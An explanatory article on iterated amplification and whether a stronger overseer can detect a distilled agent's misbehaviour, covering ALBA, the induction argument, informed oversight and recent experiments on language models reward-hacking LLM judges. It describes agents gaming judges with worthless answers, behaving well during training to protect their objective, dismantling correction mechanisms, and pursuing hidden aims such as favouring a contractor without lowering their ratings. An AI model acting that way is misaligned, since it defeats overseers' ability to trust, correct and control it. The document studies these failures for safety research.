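# Iterated amplification with an overseer stronger than the agent it trains: can it detect misbehaviour?

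## How iterated amplification puts a stronger overseer above each agent

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge. Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a first version in 2016. The method alternates between two steps. First, several copies of an existing AI agent work on a problem together, usually coordinated by a person, and take longer than a single copy would. Then the group trains a new agent to do quickly and alone what the group does slowly, and copies of the new agent form the next group. Christiano calls whoever or whatever supplies the training signal the *overseer*, which here is the group. The overseer should be more capable than the agent it trains, and Christiano argued that it should therefore detect the agent's misbehaviour more easily.

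### Work that a person cannot grade

A learning system needs a signal that separates good performance from bad. For a game such as Go, a program can compute it because the rules determine who won. For labelling photographs or driving a car, people can supply it by showing the machine what to do or scoring what it did. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) focus on tasks where neither approach works, which they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such work nor take in enough of the situation to judge how well someone else has done it.

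An agent could be trained on the eventual results of its work, but this is slow. A planner who wants to learn from the long-term health of transit systems has to wait ten years for new data. Training could instead reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues point out that an agent that pushes hard on that measure may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Direct human ratings have the same weakness when the rater can't understand the work, because training then rewards whatever looks good to the rater. In an October 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument from physics. The person in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse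 and give up a large range of things the AI might have done.

Much of the worry about supervising advanced AI starts from this picture of a weak overseer and a strong model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and becomes more so as the capability gap widens. They see nothing in current methods that would limit AI systems to human-level capability, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and, in their view, has an intuitive understanding of them far beyond any human's. Christiano proposes to avoid this situation by keeping the overseer stronger than the agent at every stage of training.

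### One round of training

The first overseer is a person, H, also written B₀. H trains a weak first agent, A₀, on tasks within human reach, where H is plainly the more able of the two. A₀ will be no better than H, but it is fast, and H can run as many copies of it as the hardware allows. So H takes on harder tasks with several copies of A₀ as assistants. Together they form the second overseer, B₁, which trains the next agent, A₁. Copies of A₁ go into B₂, and so on:

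B₀ = H

Aₙ = Distill(Bₙ)

Bₙ₊₁ = Amplify(H, Aₙ)

*Amplify* turns an agent into a stronger but slower system. *Distill* trains a fast agent from that slow system. A round is one amplification followed by one distillation. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of the current agent X.

In the paper's example of a round, the question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A single copy of Aₙ would have to make a snap judgement. In Bₙ₊₁, H breaks the question up: which design would be more useful, what would each cost in total, and what could go wrong with each? A copy of Aₙ answers each part. It can answer the question about total cost because, in some earlier round, an overseer split that question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the agent learned to give the combined answer. H then weighs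 the answers against one another, which takes facts and value judgements, such as how much a shorter journey is worth. Aₙ₊₁ is then trained on this verdict and learns to reach it without subquestions. In the next round, comparing two transit designs can be a subquestion of a larger question, such as how to plan the whole city's transport budget.

The division of labour need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies working together still provide a useful signal even if they do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel.

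The gains from each round compound. Suppose that each overseer asks k subquestions and that distillation loses nothing. A₀ then stands in for one human, A₁ for 1 + k humans, A₂ for 1 + k + k², and so on. With ten subquestions per question, A₃ approximates a team of 1,111 copies of H, even though each question in each round required only one person to coordinate ten calls to the previous agent. In this sense, if all goes well, the final agent "approximates" an exponentially large team of humans.

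However, the agent learns to approximate the team's answers, not the steps that produced them. Christiano and colleagues expect it to discard the tree of subquestions and find its own route, perhaps using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this a strength, because splitting a problem into independent pieces is often an inefficient way to solve it. It also makes misbehaviour harder for the overseer to detect. The overseer can inspect every step behind its own verdict on the transit designs, but it can't tell from the agent's agreement how the agent reached the same verdict.

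Developers distil because the agent is faster than the overseer. An overseer must consult the agent several times for every question (between 3 and 10 times in the 2018 experiments) and, at least early on, must wait for a person, while the agent only has to answer once. If developers skipped distillation and stacked one overseer on another, the amount of work would multiply at every level, and the third level in the example above would actually need more than a thousand workers. They therefore use the slow overseer to train and evaluate the agent, then deploy the agent to do the work.

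### From ALBA to the 2018 procedure

Christiano's 2016 version was called ALBA. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) presented it as a way of "bootstrapping" reward functions for reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. In his account, the hard part is producing the score, and in ALBA each agent helps produce it for its successor. The program on the slides begins by importing a reinforcement learning algorithm from a module named "capabilities", so ALBA leaves the learning algorithm largely unchanged and changes who provides the rewards. This fits Christiano's stated purpose, which was to make aligned versions of whichever AI systems perform best, so that developers have no incentive to skimp on alignment.

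ALBA proceeds in stages, with a finished agent at the end of each. The 2018 procedure blurs the stages into one continuous run of four processes:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of the current agent X, and the system records every subquestion and final answer that H chooses.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's choices.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
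4. X trains on those questions and answers.

The second model reduces the human expert's workload. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. X answers at random at the start, so the overseer is effectively the human alone. As X improves, the human does less until only coordination is left, and copies of X can eventually take that over too. OpenAI's plain-language account describes the end result as a fully automated system that handles highly composite tasks, even though it began with no direct training signal for them.

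Iterated amplification most closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, board-game programs in which a slow search through possible moves improves on a neural network's first guess and the network then learns to predict what the search would choose. In those programs, the rules of the game determine who won, and that result helps correct errors in both the network and the search. Iterated amplification has no outside score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human splits questions and combines the replies, so nothing external corrects a lasting error in that judgement.

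### Two ways to distil

Distillation can work by imitation or by reward, and the choice matters for detection.

In imitation, the overseer answers questions and the agent learns to predict those answers, as in the 2018 experiments. The overseer has to be able to produce good answers itself. The basic procedure doesn't require it to look at the agent's answers, because the learning algorithm reduces the difference between them and the overseer's. If the trained agent behaves oddly on a question outside the training examples, the overseer finds out only if someone adds a separate check.

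In reward-based distillation, the agent acts first and the overseer grades the action. For the transit question, the agent would recommend a design, and the overseer would have copies of the earlier agent check, for example, whether the cost estimate is plausible and whether the design leaves out some group of passengers. The overseer would use their reports to score the recommendation, and training would nudge the agent towards recommendations that score higher. The overseer only has to recognise good work, which is often easier than producing it, and the agent may find solutions that the overseer would not have come up with. But training also pushes the agent towards anything that scores well by mistake. The training signal therefore depends on the overseer detecting flaws, because a flaw it misses is not penalised, and is rewarded if it makes the work look better.

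ALBA used reward to train the agent, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would too. Developers would first train a model of the overseer's judgements, then train the agent to maximise that model's score. This saves the slow overseer from grading every attempt, but it adds another learned component that can be wrong.

### How far above the agent the overseer stands

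Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the traditional arguments for the difficulty of alignment rely heavily on a human trying to train a superintelligence, whereas much practical research implicitly assumes an overseer who can follow what the AI is doing. He therefore proposed working separately on how to train an aligned AI given an overseer smarter than it, and how to produce such an overseer. Earlier in 2018 he had written about ways to ensure that a model never fails catastrophically, even on rare inputs, including searching for inputs that make it fail and looking inside it to see how it reasons. He thought these were much more likely to work with an overseer "significantly smarter than the model that we are trying to train", and hoped that amplification would make one possible.

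Making the overseer "significantly" stronger than the agent is a demanding requirement. In the interview, Christiano described an agent that thinks for two seconds before each decision, overseen by a team of 20 copies that also think for two seconds each. Each copy is very slightly less able than the agent it is training, by about one small step of the learning algorithm. Any advantage the team has must therefore come from having 40 seconds of thought in total, compared with the agent's two, and from how it divides the work. Christiano called it an open question whether such a team can break up the job of judging an action well enough to stay ahead of the agent.

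The *capability gap* is how much more capable the overseer is than the agent. In iterated amplification, the designer wants a wider gap. Shah and colleagues use the phrase for the opposite situation, in which the AI system is more capable than its overseer and a wider gap means more danger.

Suppose amplification adds an amount of ability *a* and distillation loses an amount *d*. The overseer Bₙ₊₁ is then *a* above the old agent Aₙ, but only *d* above the new agent Aₙ₊₁ once training has finished. Progress requires *a* to be larger than *d*. In a staged procedure like ALBA, better distillation makes *d* smaller, so the finished agent ends up closer to the overseer that has to judge it. The 2018 procedure reduces this problem by rebuilding the overseer from the current agent throughout training, which keeps the gap near *a* for as long as extra copies still help.

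Detection depends on how much better the overseer is at judging the agent's actions, which a single measure of ability can hide. A group of copies could be far better than one copy at planning a transit system but hardly better at judging actions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described two separate jobs that this judging involves. The overseer must score ordinary behaviour accurately enough to give the agent good incentives. It must also make sure that the agent behaves acceptably in situations that rarely or never come up in training, for instance by inventing test cases that the agent cannot tell from real ones. Christiano said that researchers understood the second job less well.

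Researchers have kept the general idea but moved on from the particular procedure. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to train the model well, and it includes "amplified oversight", their term for using AI systems' own abilities to help supervise AI systems. The second includes monitoring and limits on what the model can access. It assumes that the first may fail and that training may produce a model with aims its overseers did not intend.

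## How a distilled agent can misbehave when its overseer does not

Even if the overseer in some round is competent and means well, distillation produces a new model whose behaviour nobody has specified. Many models would match the overseer's answers, or earn high ratings, on the training questions. One might be a slightly weaker copy of the overseer. Another might give the same advice as that copy on every transit system in the training set, but favour a particular contractor when a question names it. If the overseer can't tell these two agents apart, copies of the bad one may become part of the next overseer and pass the fault on.

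Christiano expects such faults to result from "specific optimization pressures in the system". He wrote this in a reply included in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano hopes to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Distillation is a risky step in this plan because it searches a vast range of possible models for one that scores well, and the score leaves out much of what the developers care about.

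### Honest mistakes and malign failures

Christiano accepts that the agent will be worse than its overseer at some things. Early in 2018 he distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a *benign* failure, the system performs badly in a situation it doesn't know how to handle, and may act erratically or be exploited by an outside attacker. In a *malign* failure, the system remains competent but uses its abilities towards a goal that its developers did not intend. For example, an agent that forgets to count maintenance in the cost of a tram line fails benignly, while one that leaves it out to help the contractor fails malignly, even if their recommendations are word for word the same.

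Christiano tries to rule out only malign failures, which systematically favour the AI system's goals over people's. Honest mistakes don't push consistently in one direction. They can still do great damage when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can, but he thinks that eliminating all of them is neither necessary nor possible. He also has a technical reason to hope that malign failures can be ruled out. Training makes a model competent only at what it practises, so a part of the model that never did anything during training can't be intelligent. A malign failure takes intelligence, so it must use parts of the model that were active during training, where an overseer has some chance of noticing it. An honest mistake doesn't need those parts and could occur anywhere.

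The boundary between an honest mistake and misbehaviour isn't always sharp. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A small error in the prediction is an honest mistake, but the search turns it into a powerful effort towards the wrong goal. He hoped to make the boundary clearer by training agents to be *corrigible*, which roughly means helping people notice and correct the agents' errors. He called this hope highly speculative.

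Some failures are so bad that developers can't wait for them to happen and then learn from them. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) gave the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Christiano counted an agent's behaviour as catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrously bad decision in a situation people have a right to expect it to handle. For powerful systems, he wanted this judgement to come from a team of humans and AI systems that was more competent than the agent.

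### Imitation and rare inputs

Imitation reduces the average difference between the agent's answers and the overseer's. That average can be very small even if the agent behaves disastrously on a few inputs. Suppose an agent misbehaves on one question in a million and trains on 100,000 questions. The chance that training includes any of the questions it gets wrong is about 10%. If people then ask the agent ten million questions, they should expect about ten failures.

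Evan Hubinger, who worked on this problem at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, considered how much reassurance a clean training record provides. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, imagined an agent with a fixed but unknown probability of behaving acceptably at each step. Suppose that every value of this probability is equally likely beforehand, that the agent behaves acceptably in all *n* steps of training, and that it then runs for *m* steps in deployment. The probability that it behaves unacceptably at least once in deployment is

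m / (n + m + 1)

If an agent completes a million training steps without misbehaving, the risk that it misbehaves in deployment is about 1% over 10,000 steps and 50% over a million. A clean training record is therefore reassuring only if deployment is much shorter than training, but developers distil a fast agent so that they can use it a lot.

The calculation also assumes that the agent gets the same mix of questions in deployment as in training. This is unlikely in iterated amplification, because the next overseer takes on harder tasks and so asks the agent new kinds of subquestions. Yudkowsky expects current training methods to produce agents that behave oddly on some inputs that look ordinary to the people who designed the training. Christiano replied that developers can keep training the agent on the questions it gets in deployment, which corrects such errors over time. He conceded that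 this fails if a single error is irreversible, for example if the agent responds to a new situation by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

Imitation does have an important advantage, because an agent that learns to predict the overseer's answers gains nothing from an answer that would fool the overseer, unless the overseer would have given that answer too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) rates several training schemes by how likely the main AI system is to exploit the helper systems that train or check it. For iterated amplification by imitation, it rates the main system's ability to do this as high, its incentive as low and the overall risk as medium. For reinforcement learning on a learned model of what to reward, it rates the ability as medium, and both the incentive and the overall risk as high. FAR AI describes these ratings as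 subjective, but the difference in incentive follows from how the two kinds of training work.

### Ratings that reward the overseer's mistakes

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a report of this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experiments on small models show the process more clearly, because researchers can compare every rating with the truth.

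Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, as agents on school arithmetic problems. The agent wrote eight solutions to each problem. Another language model, the judge, saw the problem and a solution but no answer key, and rated how likely the final answer was to be correct. Training then made the higher-rated solutions more likely. The judge was at least as large as the agent in eleven of the twelve pairings Wang tried, and 16 times as large in one of those eleven.

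The judges accepted more and more answers, but the agents hardly improved at arithmetic. On 200 problems that the agents had not trained on, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. When the smaller agent trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% within 150 steps, while the agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. The accepted errors could look reasonable. In one problem, the larger agent correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

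To check whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger agent's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges' ratings seem to explain why it had failed to improve before. The smaller agent still made no detectable progress, so its earlier failure may have had another cause. Since neither agent had detectably improved under the judges' ratings, better answers can't explain why the judges came to accept so many more of them.

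Within a model family, larger judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge, about 15 times the size of the smaller agent, went from accepting 16% of that agent's wrong answers to accepting 47%. The experiment did not test an amplified overseer, because these larger judges gave their verdicts in a single step. An amplified overseer could have given each line of a solution to a separate copy, and might well have caught the error in the sum of the pictures.

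Agents can also learn to fool a judge that starts out as the same model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own judgements of its answers to arithmetic problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accuracy was low partly because the set-up suppressed the model's reasoning, so the result is less representative of how people use such models. Zhou then held the original judge fixed and found that the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The judge that was stricter at first therefore ended up passing a larger share of wrong answers. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's pass rate barely changed.

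A judge may have many blind spots that an agent never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, started from the idea that training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the agent produces it and the judge accepts it. They defined a flaw's *exposure* as

responses per training step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of worthless answer that language-model judges sometimes mark as correct, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". In all 12 main runs in which the agent learned to exploit the judge, it began with the flaw that had the highest exposure. It began with the flaw the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. The original agent almost never gave such answers (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers first trained it to produce them occasionally.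 The experiment can therefore be used to predict which flaw an agent will exploit first once it has several to draw on, but not how often agents stumble on such flaws by themselves.

The more accurate of two closely related judges was easier to exploit. It graded the agent's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers built it from. But it accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, agents learned to exploit it in all three runs, but learned to exploit the original model in only one. So an overseer that is better at grading ordinary work may be worse at resisting an agent that trains against it.

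Agents in these experiments learned to exploit judges only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at each problem and gives accepted attempts more weight when they are rare. An accepted attempt gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight, and about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly. Iterated amplification moves on to harder tasks each round, so an agent trained on ratings would often face problems where this can happen.

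Changing how the judge reaches its verdict may help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that having models debate the answers kept the judge robust throughout training. The paper also cites another debate experiment in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

### Aims that training did not intend

Even an overseer that never gave a wrong rating could produce a malign agent. Hubinger is concerned about agents that plan, meaning they search for actions that serve some objective. Training selects agents whose actions score well but doesn't set their objective directly, so an agent with the wrong objective scores just as well if that objective calls for the right actions on the training questions. In a new situation, the agent may plan as well as ever but use that ability to do something the developers never wanted. Hubinger describes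 this as capability generalising without the objective. He also considers an agent that learns what its training rewards and behaves well so that training won't change its objective. The overseer's ratings would be little evidence of what such an agent would do once it believed training was over.

Yudkowsky compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who spread their genes but produced people with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to spread their genes. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano objected that nothing in evolution worked to prevent this, whereas developers can set up training situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, or in which the agent seems to be unobserved. They can also try to find out what the agent is anticipating. He thought breeding animals for docility was a closer comparison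 than evolving a species that cares about one precise goal. He added that even without amplification, developers could use an overseer only slightly less capable than the agent.

### The X-and-only-X problem

Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem explains why an overseer that checks only an agent's output may miss a harmful aim. X is a property that developers can easily test and train for. They want an output that the agent optimised only for X, with no hidden side effect Y. In Yudkowsky's example, the developers ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program and score it on whether it solves the cube and how many moves it takes. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory so that the hardware transmits mobile-phone signals, which would not change the score. Developers who thought of phone signals could test for them, but they can't write a simple test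 for every possible Y.

This gives careless developers an advantage. A team that wants only X can start training on a score for X, while a team that also wants to exclude every Y has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that problems of this general kind would add two years to developing a safe system.

Christiano described the problem slightly differently, saying that reinforcement learning optimises the agent only for X but is liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y. If so, the overseer might find evidence of Y in the agent's reasoning even when there is none in the finished program.

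Yudkowsky was interested in Christiano's approach because exact imitation would avoid the problem. An exact copy of a trustworthy person has that person's properties and no others, so it would hide a phone transmitter in a program only if the person would. He doubted that a near copy gives the same protection, because its safety depends largely on how it differs from the original. An imitation that behaves exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber" would be fairly safe. But if the copy's outputs are merely close to the original's by some numerical measure, a clever adversary might fit something harmful into the small difference. If the test is whether a person can tell the copy from the original, the copy might still do other things that people can't detect.

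Exact imitation may also require more ability than the agent could safely have. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI system that imitated a person perfectly would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own. Yudkowsky concluded that to make the safe copy, developers would already need a very powerful AI system that they had no reason to trust.

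Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. He proposed using a smarter overseer that has insight into the agent's reasoning and could recognise when an action serves some hidden Y, which he calls *informed oversight*. The developers would then look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, or for proof that it won't. He expected the resulting agents to be imperfect imitations that would "mess up all over the place" without working towards harmful ends. He considered both parts of the proposal hard, even if amplification supplies the smarter overseer, and wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

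## Why a stronger overseer should judge the agent correctly

Christiano's safety argument for ALBA has the form of a proof by induction. He starts with an overseer people can trust, claims that one round of training produces another trustworthy overseer, and concludes that any number of rounds will do the same. The argument depends on two unproved lemmas, one about how good the overseer is and the other about what an agent learns from a good overseer's ratings.

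### The induction

The definition of alignment used in the lemmas has to take ability into account, because a training signal that works for a weak agent can fail for a strong one. For example, rewarding a transit planner for passengers' reported satisfaction may work until the planner can manipulate the survey. So even if one agent is aligned, a more capable successor may not be.

An agent is *aligned at capacity c* if its decisions serve people's interests as well as an agent of capacity c could by trying its best. Such an agent can still make honest mistakes, such as recommending a tram line that fails for a reason no agent of capacity c could have foreseen. An agent that could have foreseen the failure and recommended the line anyway is not aligned at capacity c.

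Write cₙ for the capacity of agent Aₙ. The two lemmas are:

- *Bootstrapping lemma:* if Aₙ is aligned at capacity cₙ, then the overseer Bₙ₊₁, made by amplifying Aₙ, is aligned at a capacity well above cₙ₊₁.
- *Oversight lemma:* if an overseer is aligned at a capacity well above c, then an agent of capacity c that learns to maximise the overseer's ratings is aligned at capacity c.

The induction begins with H, who is far more capable than the first agent, A₀. By the oversight lemma, training on H's ratings produces an A₀ that is aligned at capacity c₀. By the bootstrapping lemma, copies of A₀ working with H form an aligned overseer, B₁, that is much more capable than A₁. The oversight lemma then applies to A₁, and the same two steps repeat for each later agent.

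The words "well above" make the bootstrapping lemma demanding. Suppose the oversight lemma needs an overseer at least 5 points above the agent on some scale of ability. If amplification adds 6 points, each agent can be 1 point better than the last. If it adds only 4, developers must either make each new agent weaker than its predecessor or train it under an overseer that is too close to it in ability. Whether amplification adds enough ability and whether the amplified system stays aligned are separate questions from whether the oversight lemma holds, since that lemma can fail even if the overseer is perfectly aligned and much more capable than the agent.

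### From better judgement to better actions

The oversight lemma concerns distillation by reward, in which the agent learns to choose actions that the overseer rates highly. The argument that this produces an aligned agent has four steps:

1. The overseer is more capable than the agent, so it is better at estimating how good an action is.
2. The agent should therefore defer to the overseer about any given action. Its best estimate of the action's value is the rating it expects the overseer to give.
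3. So the action with the highest expected rating is also the action with the highest expected value.
4. Training makes the agent choose the action with the highest expected rating, so the agent chooses the best action it can identify.

Deferring to a stronger judge is reasonable in everyday cases. Suppose a club chess player wants to know whether a move is good, and a grandmaster will later grade it. The player's best guess about the move should match their best guess about the grade. If they expected the grandmaster to overrate the move, they would be claiming to know something about it that the grandmaster doesn't.

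In Arbital's *Informed oversight* (2016), jessicat wrote that the overseer's rating must be an estimate of the action's value that is *efficient* relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict which way the estimate is wrong. The overseer may make large errors, as long as the agent can't tell in advance which actions it will overrate. Trying to get a high rating is then the same task as trying to do well, from the agent's point of view.

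Christiano accepts the agent's deference about a given action but thinks the argument fails at the next step, which concludes that the highest-rated action is good. The explanation starts with a model in which the whole argument works.

### A model with perfect reasoners

In *Adequate oversight*, Christiano treats the agent and the overseer as perfect Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. A perfect Bayesian makes no errors in updating and immediately sees every consequence of its evidence.

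Evidence sorts the possible worlds into groups, with worlds in the same group if the evidence can't tell them apart. The model assumes that the overseer's evidence divides the worlds more finely than the agent's does, so each of the overseer's groups lies entirely inside one of the agent's. In other words, the overseer knows everything the agent knows and possibly more. If the two also share a prior, then for every action x:

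E[ E[V(x) | overseer's evidence] | agent's evidence ] = E[ V(x) | agent's evidence ]

Here V(x) is the value of the action, which depends on which world is real, and E is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. The inner expectation on the left is the overseer's rating, which averages the action's value over the worlds the overseer can't rule out. The agent doesn't know exactly what evidence the overseer has, so the outer expectation averages over the ratings the overseer might give. The right-hand side is the value the agent expects from the action. The two sides are equal for every action, so the action that maximises the expected rating also maximises the expected value.

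A real agent doesn't have to carry out this calculation. If it meets many situations during training that look the same to it, it learns to favour the action with the highest average rating across them.

Suppose that a city has to choose between a tram line and a bus service, and that there are four equally likely worlds. The ground is firm enough for the tram in worlds 1 and 2 but not in worlds 3 and 4:

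| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the tram | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the buses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the overseer knows which world is real and the agent does not, the overseer will rate the tram at either 1 or 0. The agent expects an average rating of 0.5 for the tram and 0.6 for the buses, so it picks the buses, which is the right choice given what it knows. The overseer could do better by choosing the tram when the ground is firm and the buses otherwise, for an average value of 0.8. The agent is less capable than the overseer, but it is aligned at its own capacity.

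### When the agent and overseer have different priors

The agent and the overseer may start from different priors, P_A and P_B. Write e for the agent's evidence, h for the overseer's evidence and w for a world. The rating that the agent expects is then

Σₕ P_A(h | e) × Σ_w P_B(w | h) × V(x, w)

The first factor is the probability the agent assigns to the overseer having evidence h. The second is the probability the overseer assigns to world w given that evidence. The third is the value of action x in that world. The sums run over all the evidence the overseer might observe and every world consistent with that evidence.

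This is the same as the expected value of x under a *mixed prior*, which gives each world the probability

Q(w) = P_A(h) × P_B(w | h)

where h is the evidence that the overseer would have in world w. The mixed prior uses the agent's opinion about what the overseer will observe and the overseer's opinion about everything else. An agent that maximises expected ratings therefore acts as if it held the mixed prior.

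For example, suppose the overseer can tell only whether the real world has an odd or an even number. In either case, firm ground and soft ground are both possible. The agent thinks they are equally likely, so by its own prior the tram is worth 0.5. But the overseer starts with a good understanding of the local geology and thinks firm ground is 80% likely in both cases. It rates the tram at 0.8, and the agent learns to choose it. Under the mixed prior, worlds 1 and 2 each have probability 0.4, and worlds 3 and 4 each have probability 0.1.

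When the overseer is right about the geology, the agent benefits from its judgement without needing the same knowledge, but it also copies the overseer's mistakes. Training can correct the agent's predictions of its ratings but not the overseer's opinion about the ground, because it shows the agent only ratings and never how well the tram runs.

### One fact that the overseer lacks

Now suppose the agent has discovered that it is in world 3, while the overseer knows only that the world is 1, 2 or 3. The overseer rates the tram at 0.67, since the tram is worth 1 in two of those three worlds, and the buses at 0.6. An agent that maximises its rating picks the tram, although it knows the tram is worth nothing.

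The formula no longer applies because the overseer's average includes two worlds that the agent has ruled out. The overseer rated the agent correctly given its own evidence, and it might know far more than the agent about finance, engineering and passengers' needs. But the model requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows, and being more capable overall doesn't guarantee that it knows this particular fact.

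The overseer could be more cautious and rate each option by the worst outcome it can't rule out. The tram would then get 0 and the buses 0.6, so the agent would pick the buses. If worlds 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, this caution lowers the average value from 0.67 to 0.6. An agent that used its knowledge well would pick the tram in worlds 1 and 2 and the buses in world 3, for an average of 0.87. Caution works tolerably here because the overseer is certain about the buses. In most real decisions, it can't rule out hidden harm from any option, so judging each by its worst outcome would lead it to reject them all.

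Choosing among several options makes the problem worse. Suppose one of three possible tram routes crosses soft ground, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. A route is worth 1 on firm ground and 0 on soft ground. The overseer doesn't know which route is the bad one, so it rates each 0.67. This is a fair estimate for any route named in advance, and an agent that hadn't surveyed the ground would have no reason to disagree.

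An agent that has surveyed the ground can pick the bad route every time. Its choices will then always get a rating of 0.67 and be worth nothing. All three routes get the same rating, so the ratings neither encourage nor discourage this. If the agent has some other aim, such as helping a contractor who owns land along the soft route, it can pursue that aim without lowering its score.

Deferring to the overseer about a given action is different from trusting the highest-rated action. The agent can defer about an action that someone else names, because it has no special knowledge of that action. But an agent that searches for an action learns about it during the search. By the time it has chosen, it may know more about that action than the overseer does, even if the overseer would be the better judge of an action picked at random.

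If the overseer knew that the agent always chose the bad route, it would rate all three at 0, and the agent would turn to the buses. But the overseer would first have to learn about this habit, and the ratings it had already given would not reveal it.

### Thinking as a source of information

In the Bayesian model, the agent must have seen different evidence to know something the overseer doesn't. Real systems can also learn by thinking, so two systems with the same evidence may know different things. In an example from Arbital, the agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that it fits some complete solution. It solves the whole puzzle and hands over some of the digits. The overseer is the better solver but can't tell whether these digits belong to a complete solution. Most of the solutions it finds on its own don't match them.

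The example requires a puzzle with many solutions that are hard to find. An ordinary Sudoku has only one, so a stronger solver could solve it and compare the digits. But the point applies to any task where the agent's private work settles a question that its answer leaves open.

Christiano later looked for a definition of "better informed" that would cover thinking as well as evidence. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he considered requiring the overseer's belief about every quantity to be more accurate than the agent's. He rejected this requirement as impossible to satisfy, because learning a true fact makes some beliefs less accurate. In the tram example, suppose the true world is world 3, where the tram is worth 0. Someone who can't rule out any of the four worlds values it at 0.5. If they then learn that they are not in world 4, their estimate rises to 0.67, which is further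 from the true value.

He instead defined the idea in terms of whom an observer would trust. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's beliefs, 𝔼² the agent's beliefs and 𝔼 the observer's. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's, from the observer's point of view, if

𝔼[ X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ] = 𝔼[ 𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The left-hand side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right-hand side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. The two must agree whatever the observer learns about what the overseer and the agent believe.

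Suppose the agent has found out which world it is in, and someone tells the observer that the overseer values the tram at 0.67 and the agent values it at 0. A sensible observer will side with the agent, so the overseer's beliefs don't dominate the agent's. In the earlier case, the overseer knew that the world was 3 and the agent knew nothing, so the observer would side with the overseer's 0 over the agent's 0.5, as dominance requires.

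The failing step would hold if the overseer's beliefs dominated the agent's. Suppose the overseer rates each action at the value it expects, and the agent picks action x over action y because x has the higher rating. With dominance, the observer would still trust the overseer's estimates after learning everything the agent knew, including anything bad about x, and so would also expect x to be better than y.

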